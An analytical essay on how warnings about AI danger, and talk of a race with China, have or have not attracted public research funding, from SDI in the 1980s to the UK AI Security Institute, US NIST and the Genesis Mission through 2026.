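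The table shows how SDI's budget changed, in billions of dollars, according to the Missile Defense Agency (MDA), which now runs American missile defence.

| Fiscal year | Requested | Appropriated | Share of request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 78% |
| 1986 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 76% |
| 1987 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 67% |
| 1988 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 69% |
| 1989 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 82% |
| 1990 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 87% |
| 1991 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 64% |

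Congress doubled the Strategic Defense Initiative's budget for the 1986 fiscal year, which began three months after Parnas resigned. Even the House of Representatives, which wanted to spend less than the Senate, authorised $2.5 billion, a rise of 79%. The budget did not fall until 1991, when the Cold War was ending.

The critics may still have slowed SDI's growth. If Congress had granted the same share of the request in 1987 and 1988 as in 1985, SDI would have received about $1 billion more over those two years. But the requests were growing fast, and Congress was trying to reduce the deficit. Before the 1986 decision, the Los Angeles Times' *Program’s Foes Seek to Cut 1986 Appropriation* reported that opponents would cite the deficit and the fact that the programme had spent only 2.5% of its 1985 money. Those arguments did not depend on whether the software would work, so $1 billion is a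 generous upper limit for the combined effect of all the technical critics. Parnas was only one of them. Jonathan Jacky had explained the software problem in The Atlantic that June, as he recalls in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*.

Parnas also described why his argument persuaded few of the people who accepted the funding. Several told him they knew the software could not be built but thought the project should continue because it might fund good research. In his resignation letter, which Finn and DuPont quote, he wrote that speakers at the panel's first meeting "could not hide their delight" at the technical challenges. He thought the goals were unattainable, but pursuing them could give researchers seeking grants many years of work.

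### The fear of a new winter, 2014–2022

Warnings about very capable AI returned in 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his book *Superintelligence* that machines much cleverer than people could escape human control. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the businessman Elon Musk gave similar warnings to much larger audiences.

Some AI researchers worried that warnings about AI's dangers would harm their field. In 2016 a panel of specialists convened by Stanford University warned that if society met AI mainly with fear and suspicion, it would make mistakes that slowed AI's development, including work on making AI safe. The same year, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that favours rapid technological change, argued in *"It's Going to Kill Us!" And Other Myths About the Future of Artificial Intelligence* that alarm could lead governments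 to hold AI back and cut research funding.

Federal spending on AI research is hard to compare across these years because the government changed what it counted. The White House put unclassified spending at about $1.1 billion in 2015, including military research. From 2019 the government reported AI separately in its annual supplements on computing research (the NITRD supplements), but the usual series leaves out defence. That series begins at a little under $0.6 billion for 2018 and reaches about $1.7 billion for 2022. If the two series are joined, spending appears to fall by about half between 2015 and 2018, but most or all of that drop could come from leaving out the military.

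Within the second series, spending roughly tripled in four years. Prices rose about 17% over the same period, so real spending still more than doubled. Some of the increase may have come from relabelling, because agencies had a reason to describe ordinary computing research as AI once AI was in favour. But relabelling could have hidden a cut only if relabelled projects made up about two-thirds of the 2022 figure. Military spending was growing too. In 2018 DARPA announced plans to spend more than $2 billion on new AI research over several years.

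The cuts that the think tank feared did not come, at least in the United States. Funding might still have grown even faster without the warnings, but a small negative effect would be almost impossible to see in those years because there were other reasons to increase funding. AI had become much better at recognising images and speech, companies were investing heavily, and American officials were worried about China.

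### Warnings as advertisements

A warning that AI could take over every job, or win a war without human help, assumes that AI will work. An official who had doubted this may conclude that the field is more important than it seemed and that leaving it to others would be unwise. The person giving the warning may also be more believable than a researcher asking for a grant.

Some of the people who warned about AI concluded that the danger called for more AI research. In 2015 Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who had both called AI a threat to humanity, helped found OpenAI to build it more safely, and its backers announced pledges of $1 billion. Only a small part of that sum arrived, and it was private money, but donors were clearly willing to respond to a danger by paying for more AI research.

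Warnings and funding could also rise together without one causing the other, because visible progress in AI makes more people worry about it and more agencies want to fund it. Garvey's account of the 1960s fits this explanation, since fear and funding both declined when the promised machines failed to appear.

To tell the two apart, a historian would want a memo from the time in which an official who had doubted AI cited a warning as a reason to fund it. The closest evidence from Strategic Computing is Conway's interview, which is second-hand. It would also help to compare warnings that AI is too strong with warnings that it is too weak. If warnings attract money by advertising AI, only those that make it sound powerful should have that effect. CPSR's campaign is a poor test because CPSR gave both kinds of warning at once.

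If warnings attracted money, the Strategic Computing projects that critics called killer robots should have done better than those that drew less protest. The self-driving vehicle was the most obvious target, and DARPA cancelled it in 1988. Speech recognition drew much less criticism from CPSR and kept its funding. This is weak evidence because the vehicle had serious technical problems, but it suggests that a frightening reputation did little to protect a project once officials had seen how it performed.

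## Have warnings since 2023 brought public money to AI safety research?

AI safety research got very little public money anywhere before 2023. That year thousands of people signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development, and the heads of the leading AI companies said publicly that AI might cause human extinction. Britain and the United States then each set up a government institute to test AI models for dangers. Britain's institute is much larger, and the warnings probably help explain why it exists. But the British government had announced its first £100 million before the extinction warning, and at first it intended the money mainly to help Britain build and use AI.

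### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 March 2023 | Britain announces a taskforce on large AI models |
| 22 March 2023 | An open letter asks AI laboratories to pause for six months |
| 24 April 2023 | Britain gives the taskforce £100 million |
| 24 May 2023 | The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, meets the heads of three AI companies |
| 30 May 2023 | Researchers and company heads publish a statement on extinction |
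| 7 June 2023 | Britain announces a summit on AI safety |
| 26 October 2023 | Sunak announces the AI Safety Institute |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Governments and companies meet at Bletchley Park |
| 14 February 2025 | Britain renames its institute the AI Security Institute |

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in 2023. The letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, released eight days earlier, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. It also asked for "robust public funding for technical AI safety research", a request that attracted much less attention. By early May the letter had more than 27,000 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI.

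The statement of 30 May, published by the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, was a single sentence and included no request for money. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it.

Neither warning can explain why Britain created the taskforce, because the government announced it nine days before the pause letter, in a review of foreign and defence policy. The government wrote there that ChatGPT and Google's rival chatbot, Bard, had shown the "powerful potential" of such models, and it asked the taskforce to "advance UK sovereign capability" in them. The passage mentions no danger from AI. A month before the review, according to Tech Monitor, a member of the government's AI advisory council had told MPs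 that Britain was in an "AI arms race".

Safety was more prominent in April. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* said the taskforce would make Britain a "global standard bearer for AI safety", and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, promised to prioritise safe and reliable systems. The pause letter may have contributed to this change. But the announcement presented safety mostly as a way to get businesses and the public to trust AI enough to use it. The money was intended for computing infrastructure and buying AI for public services.

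Over the next six months the purpose of the £100 million changed, but the amount did not. In June Sunak appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead the taskforce. The UK government quoted Sunak as saying that Hogarth would build British leadership in "AI safety and development". Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* reported that the taskforce had become the Frontier AI Taskforce, "frontier" being the usual word for the most capable models. In October Sunak described the £100 million as "more funding for AI safety than any other country in the world".

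This was a large sum by British standards. The government had spent just over £2.5 billion on AI in the previous decade, according to a minister's answer reported by PublicTechnology (2023), so £100 million was about 40% of an average year's spending. But most of this money came to safety research from an existing programme.

### Who persuaded Sunak?

Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street between the April and June announcements. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), they began by politely discussing the economy before Sunak surprised his visitors by asking about the risks of AI. Two people who knew about the meeting said he wanted to know why the three had signed a "worrying declaration" comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

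That declaration must be the extinction statement, which became public six days later. Perhaps the three had already signed it and Sunak had seen a copy, or perhaps the two people were confusing separate conversations. The government's account of the meeting, published at the time, does say they discussed "existential threats", so Sunak was hearing about extreme risks in private before the best-known public warning appeared.

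Sunak's later account also emphasises what he heard in private. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to this meeting. He recalled the three men telling him that AI's abilities were accelerating, and said that "the pace of development was surprising even to them". He was speaking three years later about the origins of an institute he is proud of, but the government's account from May 2023 supports him on the main point.

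The public statement also mattered. When it appeared, Sunak said he was "looking very carefully" at the risk of extinction (STV News, *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*). A week later, the UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* cited the experts' warning in its third paragraph, before mentioning the G7 or the Downing Street meeting. Sunak (2023) quoted the statement in full in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, when he announced the institute. He said that when the biggest developers of a technology warn of such risks, "leaders have a responsibility to take them seriously, and to act".

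A head of government publicly cited the statement as his reason for setting up a new body, which is better evidence than exists for any earlier danger warning. He seems to have been impressed as much by who gave the warning as by what it said. Company heads who call their own product dangerous appear to be speaking against their interests, even if the warning also advertises the product.

Other people and motives also influenced the decision. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who advised Sunak on the taskforce, was worried about AI. *Sunak's AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (The Irish Times, June 2023) quoted him as saying that people needed to learn how to control AI models "because right now we don't". An adviser who sees the prime minister regularly may have more influence than an open letter. James Heale wrote in the Spectator that some people in Downing Street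 also thought Sunak could "score political wins" on technology. His party was far behind in the polls, and a summit of world leaders would let him look like a statesman.

Sunak may have been concerned about more than extinction. When asked in June whether he believed in an existential risk, he first mentioned jobs and misuse, then referred to "a space where people are talking about very significant risks", according to The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*.

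Donelan gave another explanation in her foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), where she called the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 "a Sputnik moment for humanity". Without ChatGPT, the warnings would surely have had a much smaller audience. But ChatGPT alone had led ministers in March 2023 to plan a programme for building and using AI. The most likely explanation is that ChatGPT led Britain to create the taskforce, and that the warnings, public and private, turned it into a safety body.

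### From one payment to a regular budget

Sunak announced no new money for safety in his October speech. He referred to the £100 million from April and announced a "further £100m" for using AI to develop medical treatments. The more important commitment came in November, when the government said it would keep the taskforce's annual funding at its 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. This looks much more like new money for AI safety than the original £100 million does, and it came after the warnings.

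Sunak lost the election of July 2024, but the Labour government kept the institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology plans to give it £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million for each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025). The department describes this as enough to "maintain current operations", but it is a 9% cut in cash terms. If prices rise by 2% a year, the institute's purchasing power in 2029–30 will be about 16% lower than in 2025–26.

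The institute's share of public spending on AI depends on what one counts. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, its £240 million for those four years is part of £2 billion for the government's plan to expand the use of AI, a 12% share. Up to £500 million goes to a new unit for "sovereign" AI. The UK government says that UK Research and Innovation, which oversees the research councils, also plans to spend £1.6 billion directly on AI over the same period. Some of this may overlap with the £2 billion, but if none does, the institute's share of the combined total is about 7%.

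Neither percentage includes military AI, and some of the research councils' money may pay for safety work. Still, 7% to 12% is a reasonable estimate of the institute's share, which is large for a subject that had almost no public money in 2022.

The institute mostly tests AI models. Its roughly 100 staff try to get models to help with weapons or cyberattacks, and check whether models might escape human control. The New York Times reports that the staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested. In 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos, a model Anthropic had withheld from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws.

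This access depends on the companies' cooperation. According to TIME, British officials asked in 2023 for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and dropped the request when the companies refused. The institute can't block a release. It often keeps its results private, so it's hard to know how much the money has improved safety.

### Grants for alignment

The institute also pays outside researchers. In May 2024 ministers announced £8.5 million for research on protecting society from AI's risks. In 2025 Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* described a £5 million programme offering grants of up to £200,000 for research on preventing misuse and protecting critical systems.

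The largest programme is the Alignment Project. Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, which is close to the problem that Wiener described in 1960. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported the launch in July 2025. By early 2026 the fund had grown from £15 million to £27 million and awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*.

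Some of this money is private. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, so governments gave at most £21.4 million. The true figure is lower because the AI Security Institute also lists Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and several charitable funders among the backers. Companies that warned about AI are therefore paying for some of the research, though they contribute a tiny fraction of what they spend on building AI.

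The project's future is unclear. Government Technology expected a second round in the summer of 2026, but the AI Security Institute's page *The Alignment Project* says the institute is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to offer other academic grants.

Ministers justified the project by its economic benefits as well as by the danger. The UK government called a lack of trust one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption and said that solving alignment would help Britain keep its "competitive edge". The institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time". A warning may have put alignment on the agenda, but the government still presented the spending as good for growth, much as it had in April 2023.

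### What did Britain drop with the word "safety"?

By early 2025 some politicians openly dismissed AI safety. On 11 February the American vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Three days later Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute.

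Many observers took this as a retreat. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* quoted a government statement that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Both had been part of its work, and the 2023 plan listed "biased outputs", privacy harms and discrimination among the things it would test for. In Fortune, Meyer (2025) quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who said the narrower approach could leave "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed".

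Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In a written statement the same day (Parallel Parliament, 2025), he also said an international report led by Bengio had warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" and not only from people misusing them. That December Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister, told Parliament that many experts took the possible loss of control over advanced AI seriously and that it "warrants close attention".

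The government therefore dropped some research on social harms and kept the research on catastrophic risks, the subject of the 2023 warnings. It did not drop social questions completely, since the institute has also published a study of how chatbots can change people's political opinions. Like the label IKBS in the 1980s, the new name may have helped the institute escape a bad reputation, by making it easier to defend to an American administration that disliked the word "safety". The small budget cut came later, and no evidence links it to the renaming.

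### The same warnings in Washington

American officials had read the same letters and used the same chatbots, but they spent far less. The government set up its own AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in November 2023. Congress allowed the institute up to $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year. The New York Times reports that it will receive about the same amount in 2026.

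On an annual basis, the British institute's funding is £60 million (about $80 million), or eight times the American institute's $10 million. Press comparisons can mislead because they set British figures covering several years beside an American figure covering one. TIME wrote in 2025 that the British institute had about ten times the American budget, and The New York Times compared £360 million of British money with the American $10 million.

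The public warnings were the same in both countries, so they cannot explain this difference. The way the two governments approve spending probably explains part of it. Sunak's taskforce reported directly to him and already had £100 million when he decided to emphasise safety. President Biden could order NIST to set up an institute, but needed Congress to pay for it. The position was nearly the reverse in the 1960s, when ARPA had the shorter chain of approval.

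The National Science Foundation (NSF) started funding safety research before either warning. Early in 2023 it invited applications to a $20 million programme on "safe learning-enabled systems", run jointly with Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that had long supported work on risks from advanced AI. It awarded the first $10.9 million that October. Open Philanthropy's offer to share the cost seems to have been enough to bring about the programme without a public statement.

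These amounts are small. The institute's $10 million is about 0.6% of what the government reported spending on AI research outside defence in 2022. Safety work's true share is higher because the NSF and the military also fund research on making AI reliable, but nobody publishes a total.

The reaction against AI safety was stronger in Washington than in London. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The White House proposed cutting the NSF's total budget by more than half for 2026, though Congress rejected most of the cut. The proposal affected nearly every science, and the administration wanted to protect AI research from the deepest cuts, so it is not evidence of a reaction against AI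 safety.

A month after renaming the institute, the White House published an AI Action Plan that called for more research on interpretability, control and robustness. Interpretability is the study of how a model arrives at its answers, and all three are standard parts of AI safety research. The plan did not specify an amount of funding. When Britain launched its alignment fund a week later, the publication Transformer noted the fund's similarity to the plan.

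So American officials mocked the word "safety" but kept funding the institute and endorsed some of the research. The warnings had brought the institute little money, and it lost little in the reaction against them. Inflation has reduced the value of the $10 million since 2024, but by much less than the gap between the American and British budgets.

### Canada and Singapore

Canada announced its AI safety institute in April 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The money was part of a C$2.4 billion AI package, mostly for computing power, so safety received about 2%. Bengio, who works in Montreal and signed both 2023 warnings, was one of the country's best-known scientists, and his concern may have made it hard for ministers to leave safety out. But the timing also fits a simpler explanation, which is that Canada needed an institute to work with allied governments, who had been agreeing since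 the Bletchley summit to cooperate through national institutes.

In May 2024, Singapore's government designated an existing centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, as its AI safety institute. It had committed S$50 million to the centre in 2022, before ChatGPT, for work on technologies for sharing data safely and checking AI systems. The whole S$50 million therefore can't be counted as a response to the warnings, although the new title probably changed what the centre worked on.

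The New York Times lists similar institutes in Australia, China, France, India and Japan. The number of institutes is a poor measure of how much money the warnings attracted, because a government can set one up by renaming a team it already employs. Summits encourage this because they give ministers a deadline for announcing something, and ministers can meet it with an institute that has a small budget.

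### The calls to slow down in 2026

By 2026 officials had test results to go on as well as predictions. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and the British institute published its test results six days later. The New York Times reported that by May the Trump administration was considering rules for vetting AI models that had some similarities to the British approach. A year earlier, the administration had removed "safety" from the name of its own institute. Mythos's demonstrated ability to break into computer networks seems to have impressed the administration more than the 2023 letters had, though it led to talk of new rules rather than a larger budget.

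On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that would let countries "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Like the 2023 pause letter, the letter came from experts, but these signatories worked for the companies they wanted to slow down.

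In November Amodei followed with a plan for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier companies would have to assess their risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei did not want a general pause. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning an industry's attempt to shape the rules for its own benefit.

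No new public money for safety research is known to have followed either proposal by early December 2026. Four months is a short time for Congress to approve anything, so it is too early to judge their effect. Amodei also asked mainly for rules. Governments would need more testers to enforce them, but could make the companies bear much of the cost.

Sacks's response shows how differently officials can treat warnings from leaders of AI companies. In 2023 Sunak met Amodei and two other such leaders, and he took their concern as a reason to believe them. Three years later Amodei had far more evidence that AI could be dangerous, but he was also asking for laws that would bind his competitors, and his company had become one of the most valuable in the world.

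## Has talk of a race moved more money than talk of danger?

In the United States, warnings about China have probably brought in more public money than warnings about AI itself, but most of that money went to chip factories rather than AI research. Congress gave AI researchers a small fraction of the amount requested in the best-known warning about a rival, and much of the money for later programmes came from agencies' existing science budgets. South Korea made a large commitment in 2016 without a campaign about a rival, just after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go.

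### A Go match in Seoul

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, won four of five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean who was one of the world's best players. Two days after the last game, South Korea's government announced it would spend 1 trillion won on AI research over five years. That was $840 million, or about $168 million a year, according to GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research*.

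The AlphaGo match drew the South Korean government's attention to AI, as researchers' promises usually do. Dostert's team chose the sentences for its 1954 translation demonstration, but AlphaGo faced an opponent who was trying to beat it, and anyone could check the score. The NZ Herald quoted Park Dae-keun, an economist at Hanyang University in Seoul, as saying that officials had not paid much attention to AI before the match, but that investing in it became a "popular government catchphrase" afterward.

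He may have been exaggerating. Two days before the announcement, ETNews' *Need for Public and Private Corporation Is Urgent* described the country as behind but mentioned AI research that the government and some companies were already doing. The plan's main project was a research centre near Seoul that several companies were setting up, and the ministry promised to pay for its core research once it was set up. Officials could hardly have arranged all this in two days, so the match more likely sped up an existing plan, and may have made it larger. It is unclear how much of the trillion won was new money.

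The match also resembled a warning about a rival, since a foreign company's program had beaten a national champion in his own country. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of the demonstration from the effect of the fear of falling behind.

### Thirty-two billion dollars

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence provides a better test because it named a rival, a sum and a date. Congress created it in 2018. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was its chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice-chair. In March 2021 the commission complained that the government was not organising or investing "to win the technology competition against a committed competitor", as quoted in GovCIO Media's *NSCAI Report*.

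The government was then spending about $1 billion a year on AI research outside defence, according to Research Professional News' *Academics, industry and officials say $1bn annual public funding should be $32bn*. The commission wanted this to double every year to reach $32 billion in fiscal 2026. It also wanted the Pentagon's AI research budget to grow from about $1.5 billion to $8 billion by 2025. Peterson (2021) reports in *AI Advocates Seek Vast Expansion of New National Initiative* that Schmidt and Work thought even these sums were probably too low and expected "hundreds of billions in federal spending in the coming years".

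The civilian total was supposed to reach $16 billion by fiscal 2025. *Innovation Lightbulb*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the actual figure at about $3.3 billion, a fifth of the target. The agency figures in NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), the government's account, add up to the same total without the Pentagon and DARPA.

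Only $1.6 billion of this was for research mainly about AI. The other $1.7 billion was for the parts of other programmes that agencies considered relevant to AI, and more than half of it came from the National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research. Relabelling existing research as relevant to AI could easily inflate this second figure.

For fiscal 2026, the year of the $32 billion target, the White House requested about $2.2 billion on the same basis, a third less than the year before. It said its AI research would help "achieve U.S. global dominance in AI". Congress rejected the deepest cuts. Liu (2026), in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, reports that the NSF, one of the main civilian funders of AI research, received about $8.8 billion in both fiscal 2025 and 2026. Civilian AI research funding therefore probably stayed closer to its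 2025 level, about a tenth of the commission's target.

The commission may not have caused even the growth that occurred. Reported spending outside defence roughly tripled between 2018 and 2022, but it began rising before the commission's report. The website of NITRD, the federal computing research programme, gives $3.1 billion for 2023, up from $1.7 billion the year before. Part of that increase comes from including military research, since Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis* lists DARPA and the Pentagon among the largest funders in the newer count. Between 2024 and 2025, two years with comparable figures, civilian spending rose by about 7%, whereas the commission had wanted it to double.

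### Why Congress paid so little

The commission could only make recommendations. Two months earlier, Congress had passed its own plan, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. According to Peterson, the act set targets for three civilian agencies that totaled a little over $1 billion a year and rose slowly. By 2025, the Energy Department reported spending about $560 million on AI research, more than twice its target of $262 million. The NSF reported $890 million, below its target of $1.06 billion.

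NIST, whose share was for standards and for reducing risks to safety, privacy and security, reported about $55 million against a target of $93 million. These are the agencies' own counts, which may include work outside the law's purpose. Still, the agency with the most responsibility for safety seems to have fallen furthest short of its target.

Limits on federal spending also held back funding for the civilian agencies. During the 2025 budget negotiations, Federal Budget IQ expected the agencies to receive less than President Biden had requested because of a spending cap. The cap applied to all civilian research, and warnings about China did not lift it.

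Private investment probably weakened the case for public funding too. American companies and investors put more than $109 billion into AI in 2024, according to CSIS, about 33 times what the civilian agencies spent on AI research the next year. CSIS argues that public money is still necessary because companies concentrate on products and neglect early research. That is reasonable, but a legislator looking for savings could easily conclude that AI no longer needed government help.

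Congress was much more generous to chip makers. The commission had suggested "perhaps $35 billion" to revive American chip manufacturing, and in 2022 Congress provided $39 billion in subsidies for factories. For research, the same law mostly authorised spending without providing the money. It set a target of almost $17 billion for the NSF's total budget in 2025, nearly twice what the agency received.

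China was a major part of the argument for the chip subsidies, but not the only part. The pandemic had caused a chip shortage that stopped car production lines, and chip factories bring jobs to the districts where they are built. The commission was one of several groups asking for the money. Its report may have helped, but the subsidies had strong support without it.

### A "Manhattan Project" for AI

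In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, another body that advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do almost any mental task at least as well as people. That project built the atomic bomb and cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, or more than $30 billion in today's money.

Congress has not funded such a programme. The closest is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order compared it to the Manhattan Project, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright also compared it to the Apollo programme, according to Physics Today's *FYI science policy briefs* (2026). But the mission aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade by applying AI to research, not to build general intelligence. *Picking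 the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from IFP, another Washington think tank, contrasts the Manhattan Project's single goal with the Genesis Mission's 26.

Its supporters often talk about China. In a letter to the energy secretary published by Rep. Wittman's office, members of Congress wrote that if America's adversaries achieved supremacy in AI, quantum and nuclear technology, "they will control the future". Darío Gil, who runs the mission, said in April 2026 that Congress would have to provide more to keep the country ahead of China.

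Little of the money is new. IFP reports $320 million in awards for a computing platform and another $294 million for research teams, and says most of it comes from the Energy Department's regular budget, including work its Office of Science was already funding. In July 2025 Congress passed a budget law that added $150 million for civilian work and $115 million for nuclear security, so the new money for AI was at most $265 million. It was not a response to the executive order, because Trump announced the mission four months after the law passed. The Biden administration had proposed a similar programme that never got past the planning stage.

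About 15 federal agencies have committed $5 billion to the mission, the largest figure attached to it. This is more than all civilian agencies spent on AI research in 2025, so it must cover several years, military work or research not previously counted as AI. E&E News' *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* describes the commitment as part of an effort to steer existing science spending towards AI.

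The White House's 2027 budget request shows how such steering can work. It would eliminate most funding for atmospheric research and cut the remaining modelling work by 76%, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The work that remained would focus on "harnessing AI" and contribute to the Genesis Mission. A climate modeller could therefore end up on a project labelled as AI with about a quarter of the previous funding.

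The same request included $1.2 billion for a new Energy Department office for AI and quantum computing. The Association of American Universities (AAU) calculated that it would also cut $890 million, or 34%, from the Office of Science's main research programmes. The cut would offset about three-quarters of the new office's budget. According to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil has disputed reports that he is diverting research funds to the mission. He may be right about grants the department has already awarded, but the request plainly favoured AI over other sciences.

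Both chambers of Congress rejected the $1.2 billion. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that a Senate draft would allow up to about $468 million for mission-related work in 2027. Congress had not agreed on a final figure by late November. Gil said that funding still limited him and that he had "no bigger priority in my life than Congress." He had been warning about China for months without winning the full sum.

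### The November 2026 report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. After a seven-month investigation, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and Moolenaar's committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that startups and large companies were adopting them because the models were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones.

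The chairmen compared this to the spread of equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese telecommunications companies. Congress had to create a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment from American networks, years after its intelligence committee first warned about it. The warning about China clearly led to public spending, but on replacing hardware rather than on research.

The chairmen recommended building an American alternative. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that they wanted the government to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computers and to tell agencies to use their products. The government could do both mostly with computers and purchasing budgets it already has. In September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported that Congress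 was also considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. No new appropriation is known to have followed the chairmen's report by early December, but only two weeks had passed, which is too soon to expect one.

### How the amounts compare

The table compares these sums with public funding for AI safety, converted to dollars a year.

| Funding | Dollars a year | What the figure covers |
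|---|---|---|
| US commission's target for 2026 | 32 billion | A request for AI research outside defence, which Congress never approved |
| US civilian AI research, 2025 | 3.3 billion | Estimated spending by all agencies except the Pentagon, about half of it within other programmes |
| Genesis Mission, 2027 | up to 468 million | A Senate draft for Energy Department work, not yet law |
| South Korea's 2016 plan | 168 million | The yearly average of an announced five-year total |
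| Britain's AI Security Institute, 2026–27 | 80 million | The institute's planned budget |
| AI research at NIST, 2025 | 47 million | All research at NIST that is mainly about AI, including standards |
| US institute for testing AI, 2026 | 10 million | The institute's approximate budget |

American civilian agencies spend about $330 on AI research for every dollar that goes to the American testing institute. If all of NIST's AI research counted as safety work, the ratio would fall to about 70 to 1, and including safety research at the NSF and the Pentagon would lower it further.

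These ratios do not measure the effect of talk about a race. The National Institutes of Health account for more than a third of the $3.3 billion, and doctors would want better tools for reading scans regardless of what China had. It is fairer to compare new sums that officials justified mainly by the race or mainly by the danger. The extra money for the Energy Department's AI work came to at most $265 million, while Britain plans to give its institute about $320 million over four years. Neither sum is large, and officials had other reasons for both. Talk of a race has clearly moved more money only if one counts the chip factories.

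### Turning a warning into a race

Warnings of danger can strengthen the case for a race if officials conclude that a rival must not get such a powerful technology first. According to Peterson, Schmidt and Work argued in 2021 that AI would become increasingly important and threatening, and that the United States should therefore be ready to spend heavily to stay ahead.

Some people who worked on AI safety have made the same argument. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had been on an OpenAI team that studied how to control very capable AI, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He took the dangers seriously, but he also argued that superintelligence would give whoever built it a decisive military advantage, and that the United States had to build it before China did. He expected the government to end up running the project.

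Moolenaar used the argument in Congress at a June 2025 hearing of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), where he called AI "the space race of the 21st century" and said the United States was in a new Cold War. In the committee's policy framework, *The US Must Win the AI Race*, he called the weights of the most advanced models their most "weaponizable" part and concluded that companies should train all such models in the United States.

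The November 2026 report has the clearest example. Chairmen Garbarino and Moolenaar wrote that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model "deemed too dangerous for general release" five months earlier. They used Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos to show how quickly China was catching up.

The committees wrote that anyone could strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars because its weights were public, but the same would be true of an equally capable American open-weight model. An American alternative would reduce dependence on China, but it would not keep such a tool away from criminals. The committees also recommended sharing more information about threats and strengthening cyber defences, which would help whichever country the model came from.

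Whether a danger is a good reason to race depends on the danger. If the fear is that China's government will use AI as a weapon, which country is ahead matters a great deal. Getting there first is much less useful if the fear is that nobody will be able to control a very capable system, and hurrying leaves less time to test it. The 2023 extinction statement did not distinguish between these fears, so officials could read it either way.

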